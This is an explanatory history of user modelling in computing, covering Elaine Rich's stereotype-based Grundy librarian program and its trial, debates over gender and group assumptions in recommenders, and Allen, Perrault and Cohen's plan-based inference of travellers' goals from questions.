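# User modelling from the first systems of the 1970s to personalized AI assistants

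## What a user model is and how the field began

A user model is the information a computer system holds about a person and uses to adapt its behaviour to them. A bookshop's website has one if it lists crime novels first for one customer and cookery books first for another. A tutoring program that skips long division for a pupil who can already do it also has one, as does a chatbot that keeps a note that its user is vegetarian. User modelling is the branch of computer science that studies how to build these models, keep them correct and use them. It began in the 1970s, and its researchers came mainly from artificial intelligence, computer-based teaching and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

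People form models of one another all the time. Elaine Rich, a computer scientist whose work did much to start the field, opens *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) with the example of someone who walks into a large library and asks for books about China. The visitor might be a small child who has just seen a television show, a high-school student with a term paper to write, a tourist planning a trip or a scholar of Eastern thought, and each of them needs different books. The librarian can see the visitor's approximate age. She assumes that the visitor does not read Chinese until something contradicts this, and she asks a question or two before recommending anything. A computer can also observe, assume and ask, but a computer of 1979 could observe very little. It could not see the user's face or clothes and had to rely on clues such as typing speed.

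Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, slightly widened a more formal definition by Wolfgang Wahlster and Alfred Kobsa. They defined a user model as a source of knowledge inside a system that contains "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" that may affect how the system behaves in an exchange. They are called assumptions because the system can be wrong. They must be explicit because nearly every program embodies some idea of its user. Rich's example is a game-playing program that chooses its moves on the premise that the opponent will always reply with the best move available. Real opponents have quirks, but nobody can look that premise up in the program or change it for one player, because it is part of the procedure. Kass and Finin were most interested in models kept in a separate store, where several parts of a system can consult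 them. Read strictly, the definition would exclude many later systems, such as a film recommender that represents each customer only as a row of numbers. Kass and Finin preferred a vague definition to one that shut out interesting cases, and the broad sense is now more useful.

According to Rich, a program needs a model of each user only if its users differ from one another and the program can vary what it does. If it can give only one answer, information about the user makes no difference.

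### Rich's three distinctions

Rich sorted user models along three dimensions, and later writers have largely kept them.

One distinction is whether the model describes a typical user (Rich's word is "canonical") or a particular individual. An attendant at a station information booth can manage with a typical user. When someone asks whether he can tell them the time of the next airport train, he gives the time instead of answering "yes", because people who ask this at a booth generally want to catch the train. Kass and Finin count even this as a user model. Rich (1983) later argued in *Users are individuals* that people often vary too much for a single typical user to serve them all. A stereotype, as the field uses the term, lies between the two. It is a stored set of traits that a system assumes of everyone in a group until evidence about the individual overrides it. A system can also mix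 the approaches. Kass and Finin imagine a database program that treats all its users' goals as alike but keeps an individual record of how much each user knows about the subject.

User models also differ in where their information comes from. Users can state it themselves, as when they fill in a settings file, or the system can infer it from what they do. If a newcomer to a program immediately uses an advanced command, the program can infer that the user is an expert. Rich called these explicit and implicit models. Kass and Finin rightly objected that she had combined two separate questions, how a system gets its information and whether the model can change while the user is at work. A system might interview a user once and never revise the result, or keep asking questions and revising. They applied the two words only to the first question, using "explicit acquisition" for asking users about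 themselves and "implicit acquisition" for inferring from what users do or say. In practice the two methods blend. Rich classed her own program as implicit, although it began by asking new users for a few words about themselves, because it inferred most of its assumptions from those words.

The remaining distinction is between short-term and long-term information. The topic under discussion and the goal of the moment are short-term, and a system can discard them when the conversation ends. Information about a person's knowledge of a subject or likely goals stays useful from one session to the next. Rich saw that the two kinds raise different difficulties. With short-term information, the hard part is noticing that something has changed. A long-term model often doesn't need to track momentary changes, but Kass and Finin point out that its entries may also go out of date, so a good system needs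 some way to tell which ones have.

Rich chose to work on individual, inferred, long-term models, partly because people find it annoying to describe themselves to a machine and do it inaccurately, and partly because researchers in language understanding were already studying short-term models.

### Goals, knowledge, preferences, traits and behaviour

Kass and Finin use a question to a university course adviser to show why a system may need to know a person's goals. A student asks whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester, and the answer is no. If the student wants to take that course with Smith, the helpful reply is that Smith will teach it the year after. A student who only wants the course needs to hear that Professor Jones is teaching it, and one who wants to study with Smith needs to hear what else Smith is teaching. The question is the same in each case, so the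 adviser has to know something about the student already. People usually also have a plan, a sequence of actions for reaching their goal, and a system may need to recognize the plan to point out that it will fail.

A user model can also record what the user knows or wrongly believes. For example, someone who moves to a new text editor may make mistakes out of habits from the old one, and a help program with a record of that experience could correct the misunderstanding behind them. The model may include traits too, which are relatively lasting characteristics such as age, profession or temperament. Kay and McCalla (2012), in *Coming of age*, recall that early models concentrated on users' beliefs and knowledge, whereas later ones also covered emotional states, learning styles and physical or social surroundings.

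Writers on personalization use the word "preference" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "person A prefers X to Y". A goal, by contrast, is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about. If a traveller's goal is to reach the airport by five, a preference for trains over taxis helps determine how they get there. People also have preferences about things they cannot pursue, such as which ticket wins a lottery.

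A behaviour pattern is a regularity in what someone does, and it can differ from what the person prefers. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and so buys only small bags. The pantry's records show the bags emptying fast, so it orders larger ones, and then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat but leaves the owner worse off. Economists have largely not adopted Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference purely by choice, which would remove the distinction between the two.

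There is evidence that the gap between clicks and preferences matters in real systems. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report an audit of Facebook, which found that in the United States its main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for how much the content interested the user. In India the same happened to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. Yet in a survey, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The survey alone is weak evidence, since people may give the answer about race that they think proper. But Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users choose among more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Hasty clicking therefore seems to explain a good part of the bias, and a model that treats clicks as preferences will reproduce the effects of that haste.

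According to Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* (2001), academic systems of the early 1990s represented what was in the user's mind and treated behaviour only as evidence for it. Commercial systems at the end of that decade often went straight from an observed action to an adaptation, without recording any interest or goal. The commercial approach is simpler and avoids some doubtful assumptions about the user's mind, but what such a system has learned is hard to reuse for other purposes.

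### Cold start and uncertain inferences

Every system that adapts to individuals faces the problem of cold start, which is how to adapt to a user about whom it knows little or nothing yet. Rich gave several reasons why asking users about themselves is of limited use. It can take a great many questions. Some people cannot answer, such as a student who does not know which of his own beliefs are mistaken, and others would rather not. She also cited psychological experiments in which people were bad at reporting on their own thinking, and others in which people asked to describe themselves tended to mention whatever set them apart from the group. Observing what users do avoids these problems, but the system may need many sessions to gather enough information.

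Rich's answer was the stereotype, in which one fact about a person brings in a whole set of assumptions. Most people who are told that someone is a judge will assume, until shown otherwise, that he or she is probably over forty, well educated and fairly affluent. A recent method for language models rests on much the same idea, but uses statistics instead of ready-made groups. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) starts from the observation that preferences are correlated. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often also value worked examples. The method first learns these correlations from other people's complete preference profiles. It then asks a new user the questions whose answers will be most informative, updates its probabilities after each reply, and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. Its predictions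 reached 80.8 per cent alignment with users' true preferences, against 68.5 per cent for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and it took at most two fifths as many interactions. However, it needs complete profiles of other people to begin with.

Assumptions based on a group will be wrong for some of its members, and Rich designed her system around this problem. Each item in a person's model had four parts: an attribute, its value, a confidence value (a number for the system's certainty) and justifications, which recorded the evidence or inference behind the item. If the system assumed a user was affluent and the user turned out to be short of money, it could trace the mistake to the judge stereotype rather than to anything the user had said. Rich borrowed the treatment of uncertainty from MYCIN, a medical program that had to weigh inconclusive symptoms.

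Inference from behaviour is also uncertain because one action can fit several explanations. A person who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or may wrongly believe that the place is closed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows formally that when a model allows for false beliefs and for biases such as weakness of will, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences. People judging the same actions also offered a range of explanations. More observation resolves some of this ambiguity, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that it is not enough. A thousand empty bags would let the pantry predict the next one very accurately but would not reveal that the owner wishes there were fewer. To infer that, the designer needs some account of how wants turn into actions.

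### From the 1970s to language-model assistants

Histories of the field, such as Kobsa's, usually name two starting points. The first is the work on dialogue by Raymond Perrault, James Allen and Philip Cohen, beginning with their 1978 paper *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*. To respond sensibly to a remark, a computer needs a representation of the speaker's beliefs and goals, which it can infer from the remark itself. Allen's program for a train station, which inferred travellers' goals from their questions, came out of this work. The second starting point is Rich's 1979 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, with its librarian program, Grundy. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *User Modeling and User Profiling*, credit these four people with introducing the notion of a user model.

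The usual account of how user modelling began leaves out research on computer-based teaching. *Student Models in Computer-Aided Instruction* (Self, 1974) appeared five years before Rich's thesis, and a student model is a kind of user model. BUGGY, a program of the late 1970s that represented the errors in children's arithmetic, belongs to the same line of work, as does the later technique of knowledge tracing, which estimates which skills a student has mastered. The omission probably reflects how separate the research communities were. According to Kobsa's *Preface* (2001), researchers on dialogue, tutoring systems and human-computer interaction were still noticeably divided when the field's journal started in 1991.

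The field did not have its own workshop until August 1986, when Kobsa and Wahlster hosted one at Maria Laach in West Germany. It dealt with dialogue systems, and Carberry, in *First International Workshop on User Modeling*, lists among its topics what a user model should contain, how to construct one and how to develop general-purpose systems. GUMS, the first general-purpose system, appeared the same year, and BGP-MS and um followed in the 1990s. The journal *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction* served about 300 active researchers when it was founded. By 1994 the workshop had become a conference, and in 2009 it merged with the conference on adaptive hypermedia, which are web pages and similar documents whose links and contents change to suit the reader.

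Standards of evidence also changed, which matters for judging the older systems. Kobsa recalls that the journal's early reviewers were pleased if an author had even partly implemented a theory. A decade later, they also wanted measurements showing that users benefited. By then, articles with such evaluations had nearly doubled between the journal's first four years and its latest four.

By then commercial software was using these ideas. Microsoft's Lumière project tried to infer what users of office software needed help with, and the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, reached millions of them. Online shops took up personalization in earnest in the late 1990s, and Kobsa counted around fifty commercial tools. Some assigned customers to groups by age, sex and similar data, which was Rich's stereotype approach under another name. Others, including one that grew out of the GroupLens research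 project, used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from those of people with similar recorded choices. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations, began in 2006, and from the later 2010s much of the research used neural networks.

In *Editorial note*, written as he gave up the journal's editorship, Kobsa (2016) recalls that the original idea of a computer adapting to each user was "a bit quixotic" when many office workers still used terminals connected to a mainframe. He reports that personalized recommendations now accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of purchases on Amazon and 70 per cent of viewing on Netflix. The academic field remained small, however, and User Modeling Inc.'s conference typically drew 130 to 190 people, according to its *Announcements* (2017).

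Assistants that run on large language models are the latest stage. They can take a user model as ordinary text, and *Promptile* (2026) lists the usual materials as user profiles, past interactions, things the user has written and traces of behaviour. Some research systems build a general model of a person by observing everyday computer use. Developers can also fit reward models, which score how good an answer is, to individual users, and assistants such as ChatGPT now keep a memory across conversations. Rich's distinction between what users state and what a system infers has become harder to apply, because a language model may draw conclusions about its user that nobody asked for and that are not recorded anywhere. *Tailored to you* (2026) personalized a model with conversation summaries and questionnaire answers and told it not to speculate beyond them, so the experiments did not measure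 the effects of the model's own inferences. Earlier work had found that such inferences can lead to stereotyping, in the everyday sense of the word.

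## Grundy, a librarian program that reasoned from stereotypes

Rich tested her ideas about user models in Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian suggesting novels to people looking for weekend reading. She chose this task because readers differ a great deal and there are many books to choose from. Grundy stored information about books and stereotypes separately but used the same vocabulary for both. If it could describe a reader as fond of suspense, it could also describe a book as suspenseful. By the end of Rich's trial, it held 90 stereotypes and recognized 153 words that people might use to describe themselves.

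### From a few words to a full model

The vocabulary consisted of "facets", Rich's term for the attributes a model can contain. Many are scales from −5 to +5, such as tolerance of violence, piety or liking for romance, with 0 as the midpoint. Others are lists, such as the strengths a reader admires in a character, with a number for each item. A few, such as politics, take a word as their value. Every prediction in a stereotype has a confidence value from 0 to 1000, which estimates how likely a member of the group is to have the trait. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype predicts a liking for thrills of 5 with confidence 700 and a liking for romance of −5 with confidence 500. It has no entry for piety, while FEMINIST predicts piety of −5 with confidence 800 and has no entry for thrills. A user normally fits several stereotypes, so one can supply predictions that another lacks.

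Grundy activated stereotypes through triggers, each of which linked an observable event to a stereotype and had its own confidence value. Most triggers were words, but others depended on the answer to a question about television. If a user did not watch it, the program activated NON-TV-PERSON, which predicted an educated and serious reader, with confidence 800. Rich did not treat this as certain because the person might be unable to afford a television. One stereotype could also trigger another, as SCIENTIST triggered EDUCATED-PERSON. If a second trigger activated a stereotype that was already active, the program raised its confidence in the stereotype and in both triggers.

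Rich arranged the stereotypes in a hierarchy, with ANY-PERSON at the top. Below it is RELIGIOUS-PERSON, then CHRISTIAN and JEW, and below CHRISTIAN are CATHOLIC and PROTESTANT. Activating one stereotype activates all those above it, so Rich had to write down only once what Christians have in common. Where two levels disagree, the more specific one wins. Rich expected religious people to be pious but thought this less likely of Jews, so JEW overrides the piety entry it would otherwise inherit. A stereotype can also have two parents. For example, MARXIST is below both LEFT-WING-PERSON and RADICAL. Later general-purpose systems offered stereotype hierarchies too.

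The ANY-PERSON stereotype supplies a cautious default for every facet, with very low confidence, so that almost any other evidence replaces the default. Rich also meant the stereotype to keep the program from offering a new user something offensive.

The result is the "user synopsis", Grundy's model of one person. Rich prints the synopsis of a user whose name the program took to be female and who had described herself as a feminist and an intellectual. From the name and those two descriptions Grundy filled in 27 facets. These are six of them:

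| Facet | Value | Confidence | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 | 900 | INTELLECTUAL |
| Liking for romance | 3 | 696 | WOMAN |
| Tolerance of violence | −5 | 597 | WOMAN |
| Politics | liberal | 910 | FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
| Piety | −3 | 423 | WOMAN, FEMINIST, INTELLECTUAL |
| Suspense | 0 | 100 | ANY-PERSON |

The confidence in each entry depends on how strongly the stereotype predicts the trait and on how well the stereotype seems to fit the user. Rich does not say how the two are combined, but judging by her figures, the program seems to multiply them. The confidence values that rest on WOMAN alone are 497, 597, 646 and 696, which is what 500, 600, 650 and 700 become if the program is 99.5 per cent sure that WOMAN applies and drops the fractions.

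When stereotypes make the same prediction, Grundy's confidence in it rises. The FEMINIST stereotype alone predicts liberal politics with confidence 700, but the synopsis has 910. MYCIN, the medical program from which Rich borrowed her treatment of uncertainty, had a rule for supporting evidence that would give exactly 910 if INTELLECTUAL also predicted liberal politics with confidence 700. Under that rule, the second prediction adds 70 per cent of the difference between 700 and 1000.

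Grundy's sources disagreed about piety. On a numerical scale, Grundy averaged the predictions, weighted by confidence. Rich prints only one of the three predictions behind the −3, FEMINIST's −5 with confidence 800. Suppose the other two, with numbers invented here, were WOMAN's +1 with confidence 500 and INTELLECTUAL's −4 with confidence 700. The weighted sum is −4000 + 500 − 2800 = −6300, and dividing it by the total confidence of 2000 gives −3.15, which rounds to the −3 in the synopsis. The confidence of 423 is well below FEMINIST's 800 because Grundy lowered its confidence in any value on which its sources conflicted.

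Averaging can mislead. If one stereotype predicts −5 and another +5 with equal confidence, the result is 0, the same as for a person with no strong views, although the user is probably at one end or the other. Only the list of justifications would distinguish the two cases.

### A recommendation that failed

Rich illustrates the program with a conversation. A new user types the name John Greene, and Grundy activates the stereotypes ANY-PERSON and, because of "John", MAN. It asks him to describe himself in a few words. It does not recognize "unconventional", "open" or "direct", so it invites him to add more, and he enters words including "jewish" and "eccentric". Because of the MAN stereotype, the synopsis now describes him as tolerant of violence and suffering, fond of suspense and fast plots, and uninterested in romance. It also describes him as an optimist, based on other words he typed,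 and lists an interest in exploration, in art versus science and in God.

To choose a book, Grundy picked a facet at random from those on which the user was well away from the middle and the confidence was fairly high. It then compared each book that the facet suggested with the whole synopsis of the user and took the best match. For Greene, the facet was liberal politics, which the program had inferred from "Jewish", and the book was Susan Cahill's *Earth Angels*, about a girl who goes through Catholic schools and becomes a nun but leaves a few days before her final vows.

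Greene had not read the book, so Grundy described it, again using the synopsis to decide which features to mention. The program mentioned the conflict over man's relationship to God, a main character's intelligence and independence, the liberal politics and the touch of romance. Greene said it did not sound good.

Grundy then went through its reasons for the choice, beginning with the least certain ones and those most likely to cause trouble in general. It asked whether the problem was the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the politics, and Greene said no to each. It then asked whether he was interested in the relationship of man to God. He said he was not, and Grundy stopped and corrected the synopsis. Rich defends the original guess as reasonable, since people who mention a religious group are often interested in religious ideas, but she notes that the word may refer to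 an ethnic group instead.

The correction was useful, but the program could only find faults that it had a question for. Greene might also have been put off by a novel about a convent, whatever he thought about God. Rich accepted that there might be other problems and left them for later, because she wanted the program to ask as little as possible. Her 1983 article explains that Grundy did not simply ask "Why not?" because a user might reply that the main character reminded her of her dentist, and the program could not have used that answer.

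Grundy's next suggestions suited Greene better. It had inferred from "eccentric" that he might like characters who live in a world of their own, so it suggested *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he had read and liked. Grundy treated this as direct evidence and used the book's features to update the synopsis. Its next suggestion, Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, appealed to him. At the end of a session, the program saved the synopsis in a file for the user's next visit.

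### How the stereotypes changed

Grundy could also use what it learned from one user to adjust the stereotypes it applied to later users. When it received new information about a facet, it looked up which stereotypes had contributed to the facet's current value and which triggers had activated them. If the information confirmed a stereotype's prediction, Grundy raised its confidence in the prediction and in the triggers. If the information conflicted with the prediction, Grundy lowered both, because it could not tell whether the stereotype was wrong about the group or the trigger had put the user in the wrong group. This would lower its confidence in some correct predictions, and Rich relied on later users to restore it.

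The online copy of Rich's article scrambles the layout of the formulas, but one reading fits her description of how they behave. For a value on a scale it is:

new value = (old value × C + observed value) / (C + 1)

C is a constant that determines how much the past counts, and Rich says only that it must be large. With C at 9, if MAN predicts 5 for suspense and a man turns out to be at 0, the prediction drops to 4.5. Ten such men in a row would bring it down to about 1.7. For confidence the rule is:

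new confidence = old confidence ± (confidence in the new information / old confidence)

The sign is plus for confirmation and minus for conflict. Rich remarks that low confidence ratings rise easily and high ones with difficulty. The steps are tiny on the scale of 0 to 1000. A prediction with confidence 600 moves by only 1.5 points when it meets evidence with confidence 900, so over a short trial nearly all the learning would have to come from changes in the predicted values.

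Rich knew that a constant C was crude, because new evidence should count for less as cases accumulate. But the program would then have to store a count with every prediction, which she thought would take too much space. She also considered using the confidence value in place of the count, but it is a poor substitute. There may be plenty of evidence that half of a group has one trait and very little that 80 per cent have another, yet the second prediction would get the higher confidence. Grundy could not add or remove a stereotype's facets, and it never created new stereotypes, although Rich thought a later version could find them by looking for patterns in its stored models.

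The clearest change was in MAN, the stereotype that Grundy used most. It initially predicted that men want very fast-moving, suspenseful books, but its values for pace and suspense fell considerably during the trial. Rich had written it to describe all adult American men, but the men who used the program were university faculty and graduate students, who also liked philosophical novels and literary classics.

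### The trial

Twenty-three people used Grundy. The program suggested books to each of them based on its user model, then suggested some more at random. Rich counted a suggestion as good if the user said they might like the book. Of the suggestions based on the model, 102 were good and 39 were bad, a success rate of 72 per cent. Of the random ones, 54 were good and 60 were bad, a success rate of 47 per cent.

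The gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Rich's 1983 article gives the probability of a chance result as less than one in a billion. That seems too low, since an ordinary chi-squared test on the four counts gives about one in 20,000. Even this test treats the 255 answers as independent, although they came from only 23 people.

The experiment does not show how much of the 25-point difference came from better choice of books. With the model, Grundy also mentioned features of each book that were likely to appeal to the user, whereas in the random condition it chose the features at random, so some of the difference may come from more appealing descriptions. The random suggestions also always came last, when users may have been tired of the exercise. Rich added some words, stereotypes and triggers during the trial in response to the conversations, so later users used a program that she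 had partly adjusted to the earlier ones.

The comparison also does not show that the stereotypes were responsible for the result. By the time a user had turned down a book or two and answered Grundy's questions, the model contained a good deal of information that came directly from the user. Rich did not test a version that learned only from such answers, or one that made the same sensible suggestions to everybody. The second test was important because the users came from one university and probably had a lot in common. For example, Grundy predicted that ten of them would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine said that they were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest but was definitely not interested. Rich presents this as a reminder that stereotypes are fallible, but she does not report what the other thirteen users thought about art and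 science. If most of them were interested too, the nine successes are weak evidence for the stereotypes.

Finally, "good" meant that a short description sounded appealing. Nobody checked whether users went on to read the books or enjoyed them. The trial does support Rich's more modest conclusion that an incomplete and partly wrong model can still be better than none.

### For and against hand-written stereotypes

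Rich wrote the first stereotypes from her own intuitions about people and their reading, without collecting any data. She knew that the word "stereotype" had bad associations and asked readers to take it in a purely descriptive sense. She argued that traits cluster, so that a wealthy person, for instance, is likely to have travelled more than a very poor one. In *Building and Exploiting User Models* (Rich, 1979), she called stereotypes "inherently imperfect" but found that they contributed significantly to useful models. As safeguards, Grundy held its opening assumptions with little confidence and revised them as evidence came in.

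The first safeguard is incomplete, because ANY-PERSON's defaults have very low confidence but the assumptions about sex do not. In the synopsis above, the user has the lowest possible tolerance of violence, with confidence 597, only because she is a woman. In the 1983 version of the procedure, Grundy excluded any book that exceeded such a limit. A woman who enjoyed violent thrillers would probably not have been offered one, so she would have had nothing to object to, and the program would have had little chance to find its mistake.

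Revision has a similar weakness. As Rich says, only the stereotypes in frequent use could change much over twenty or so users, so stereotypes of groups that rarely appeared among the users would keep the designer's guesses longest. Rich found the shift in MAN encouraging, because a program installed in several communities could adapt to each of them. But the men liked philosophical novels because they were academics, so the change belonged in the stereotype Grundy already had for intellectuals. If a male electrician had used the same terminal afterwards, Grundy would have applied a stereotype of men adjusted to fit academics.

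A more general worry is that a system may confirm its own guesses. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed five years of research on search and recommendation and found 73 papers that used gender as a variable, 21 of them to personalize results. They advise against personalizing by gender, even for new users about whom nothing else is known. If a system starts by showing women romances, some women will click on them, and the system will take the clicks as evidence about women, even though the same users might have clicked on any comparable book. They present this as a risk that needs study and do not claim to have measured it. Rich had recognized a similar problem. She cited psychological work showing that people notice and remember what fits their stereotypes, and hoped that a computer would do better because it has no emotional attachment to them. She left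 open whether a program's view of its users might be too biased for it to learn. Grundy could not avoid the problem entirely, because its early assumptions determined which books it showed and which questions it asked.

Assumptions about groups often contain some truth. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found common beliefs about men's and women's taste in film to be accurate in direction. But a belief can be right about the direction of a difference and wrong about its size, and a value such as −5 specifies both. The study surveyed 630 people to establish what the beliefs were, then showed that an algorithm could work out users' gender from their film ratings better when it had this information. The link between group and taste is therefore also a threat to privacy, because people's ratings can reveal their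 gender.

Real services have used such links successfully. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes an experiment on the search engine Yahoo!, where women who typed "Wagner" usually wanted the composer and men usually wanted a brand of paint sprayer. Adjusting the results by gender made users more satisfied. Unlike Rich, the experimenters had measured the difference before they relied on it. The same work objects that stereotypes pigeonhole people and take a lot of labour, since somebody must classify every item by hand to match them. That labour limits how many books a program like Grundy can handle, which was probably a bigger practical obstacle than the offence its assumptions might cause.

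Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, leaned towards caution and advised designers to concentrate on the properties that the system's decision depends on. She imagined a travel program whose customer does not want to go by train on a Sunday. The program could conclude that the customer is religious and phrase its replies accordingly, but it has no good reason to, and it only needs to say which trains there are. An old woman may well be religious, but it can be hard to establish whether a particular old woman is. A librarian program's decision depends on the reader's tastes in books, and the reader's sex and religion are only indirect evidence of them. Grundy could have asked Greene directly about violence or religious themes.

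Rich would reply that asking about 27 facets takes a long interview. Sparck Jones also thought that limited modelling of this kind may be all a task requires when a system cannot find out much about its users. It suits recommending novels especially well, because a bad guess wastes a few seconds of the user's time and usually brings a correction.

Purificato and colleagues trace several systems from the 1990s and early 2000s to Grundy's example. Grundy listed each assumption with a number and a reason, which let Rich see that the MAN stereotype had drifted and explain why. A language model's assumptions about groups are not listed this way.

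## The train-station program that inferred travellers' goals

Grundy modelled what its users generally liked, but a clerk at a station information desk needs to know what a traveller is trying to do at that moment, often from a single sentence. Between 1978 and 1980 Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who began this work at the University of Toronto, studied how a computer could infer this. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers "At 6:15 at Gate 7". The clerk mentions the gate, which the passenger did not ask about, because someone who asks this probably wants to catch the train and needs to know where it leaves from. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argued in *Beyond question answering* that people also expect and want computers to respond to their unstated goals and plans.

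### Speaking as part of a plan

The approach combines an idea from philosophy with one from artificial intelligence. J. L. Austin and John Searle had pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as making a request or giving a warning, which philosophers call speech acts. AI researchers had written programs that planned physical actions. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault described speech acts in the same terms as physical ones, so that a single plan could contain both.

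A planning program describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Passing the salt has the precondition that you have it and the effect that someone else has it. Reaching for the salt has the precondition that it is near you and the effect that you have it. The program plans backwards from a goal. If the goal is for Ann to have the salt, Bob can pass it to her. If Bob does not have it, getting it becomes a new goal, which he can achieve by reaching for it if it is near him.

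Speech acts affect what other people believe and want. A belief here is whatever a person takes to be true, even if it is false, and wants are the person's goals. Perrault and colleagues left out feelings and obligations, so they could not yet deal with promises. In their scheme, informing someone that a train is late only makes the listener believe that the speaker thinks it is late. The listener must still decide to accept the claim. The researchers made this a separate step but let it follow automatically, and admitted that this trivialized how people come to be convinced.

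They treated a question as a request that the listener inform the speaker of something. A passenger who asks which gate a train leaves from doesn't know the gate but must believe that the clerk does. The program therefore needs a way to record that the clerk knows which gate it is, without specifying the gate itself. Recording only that the clerk believes the train has a gate would not be enough.

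Cohen's program, OSCAR, used these definitions to decide what to say. In one example, OSCAR's goal is to enter a closed room, and it assumes the user is inside. It asks him to open the door unless, according to its model, he already intends to. If the door needs a key and, according to the model, he does not know where the key is, OSCAR plans to say, "Please open the door. The key is in the closet."

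### From a question to a plan

Allen's program played the clerk and inferred the plan behind what a traveller said. Its rules reversed the steps of planning, and each gave only a plausible conclusion. If a person wants to do something, they probably want its effects. If they want a precondition of some action to hold, they probably want the action done. If they want to know whether something is true, they may want it to be true.

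Allen and Perrault (1979), in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, apply these rules to the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?":

1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. Someone who wants to know whether this is so may want it to be so. The passenger wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk must know the time in order to tell it. The passenger wants the clerk to tell it.
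4. The effect of telling is that the passenger knows. The passenger wants to know the departure time.

The program then searches the plan for obstacles, which are goals the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. Here the obstacles are the goals in steps 1 and 4, and the answer "Yes, at 3:15" addresses both.

The clerk can tell that a traveller needs the gate once the inferred plan includes the journey. Perrault and colleagues give the example of a traveller who says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The clerk expects people at the desk to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor is departing and this traveller wants to board it. The traveller already knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk answers "Gate 8". The same reasoning explains the reply about Montreal, except that the passenger there knew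 neither the time nor the gate.

### Scoring rival plans

Several rules could apply to the same remark and lead to different plans. So the program built partial plans forward from what the speaker had said and backward from the goals it expected the speaker to have, and looked for places where they met. It scored each partial plan and worked next on the most promising one.

In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980), a plan's score fell if it included an action that the person could not do or whose preconditions were false, or if it would bring about something already true. This is why "Can you pass the salt?" is normally a request. As a question about the listener's abilities, it would be an attempt to find out something the speaker already knew. When one step allowed several incompatible conclusions, the program divided the score among them, so a guess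 counted for less when it had many alternatives.

The program favoured plans that fitted a goal the traveller was expected to have. Perrault and Allen illustrate the idea with an employer who tells a room of job applicants that she wants to know how many can write a certain kind of program, then asks each of them "Can you write" one. Because the applicants know her goal, they should answer the question rather than start writing the program.

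Sometimes the clerk cannot tell from the scores which goal the passenger has. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a train from there. The clerk's next goal is then to find out which, and the same planning method produces the question "The train to Windsor?" When the passenger says yes, the clerk returns to the original plan and gives the time.

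### Intended and keyhole recognition

A parent leaving a child at the station might ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes or no. A stranger who asks the clerk the same question wants the departure time. Allen and Perrault point out that the clerk may give the time in response to either a literal question or an indirect request, but only in an indirect request did the speaker mean the clerk to work out what was wanted. In response to a literal question, the time is a helpful extra. The difference matters when the clerk cannot give the departure time, because a plain "no" is enough to answer the literal question, while a request also calls for a reason.

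By default, the program assumed that the speaker intended the listener to draw the inference. It dropped this assumption if the remark supported several inferences equally well, since the speaker could not then have counted on the listener to choose the right one.

Later researchers call this intended recognition: the speaker wants the listener to recognize the goal and chooses words to make that possible. *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* gives the example "My toe is turning blue", which works as a request to step off the speaker's foot only if the listener recognizes that purpose. In keyhole recognition, the system only watches someone who is doing something else. Kautz (1997), in *Plan Recognition*, credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. WIZARD, a help program for the VAX/VMS operating system, used keyhole recognition. According to Kass and Finin, it compared the user's commands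 with a library of inefficient ways of doing things and interrupted when it recognized one. Microsoft's Lumière later watched users too, but attached probabilities to their goals.

Keyhole recognition is usually harder, because people typing commands have no reason to make their purpose clear to an observer. *Planning and plan recognition* explains that a watching system should consider only plans the person could carry out alone, whereas a speaker's plan may depend on the listener's help. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine actions and instructions to infer the shared goal of a cooperative team in which one member may instruct another.

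### What the program could and could not do

Perrault and Allen tested the program by having it act as the station clerk. It took simple English sentences as input and output the speech acts it recognized, and it handled all the examples in their article. They report no trial with real travellers and no count of the questions it misread, and they did not compare it with a program that answered only what people asked. Rich's trial of Grundy was flawed, but it tested the program with 23 people. The station examples show that the rules can produce sensible readings, but not how often they would do so for sentences the designers had not chosen.

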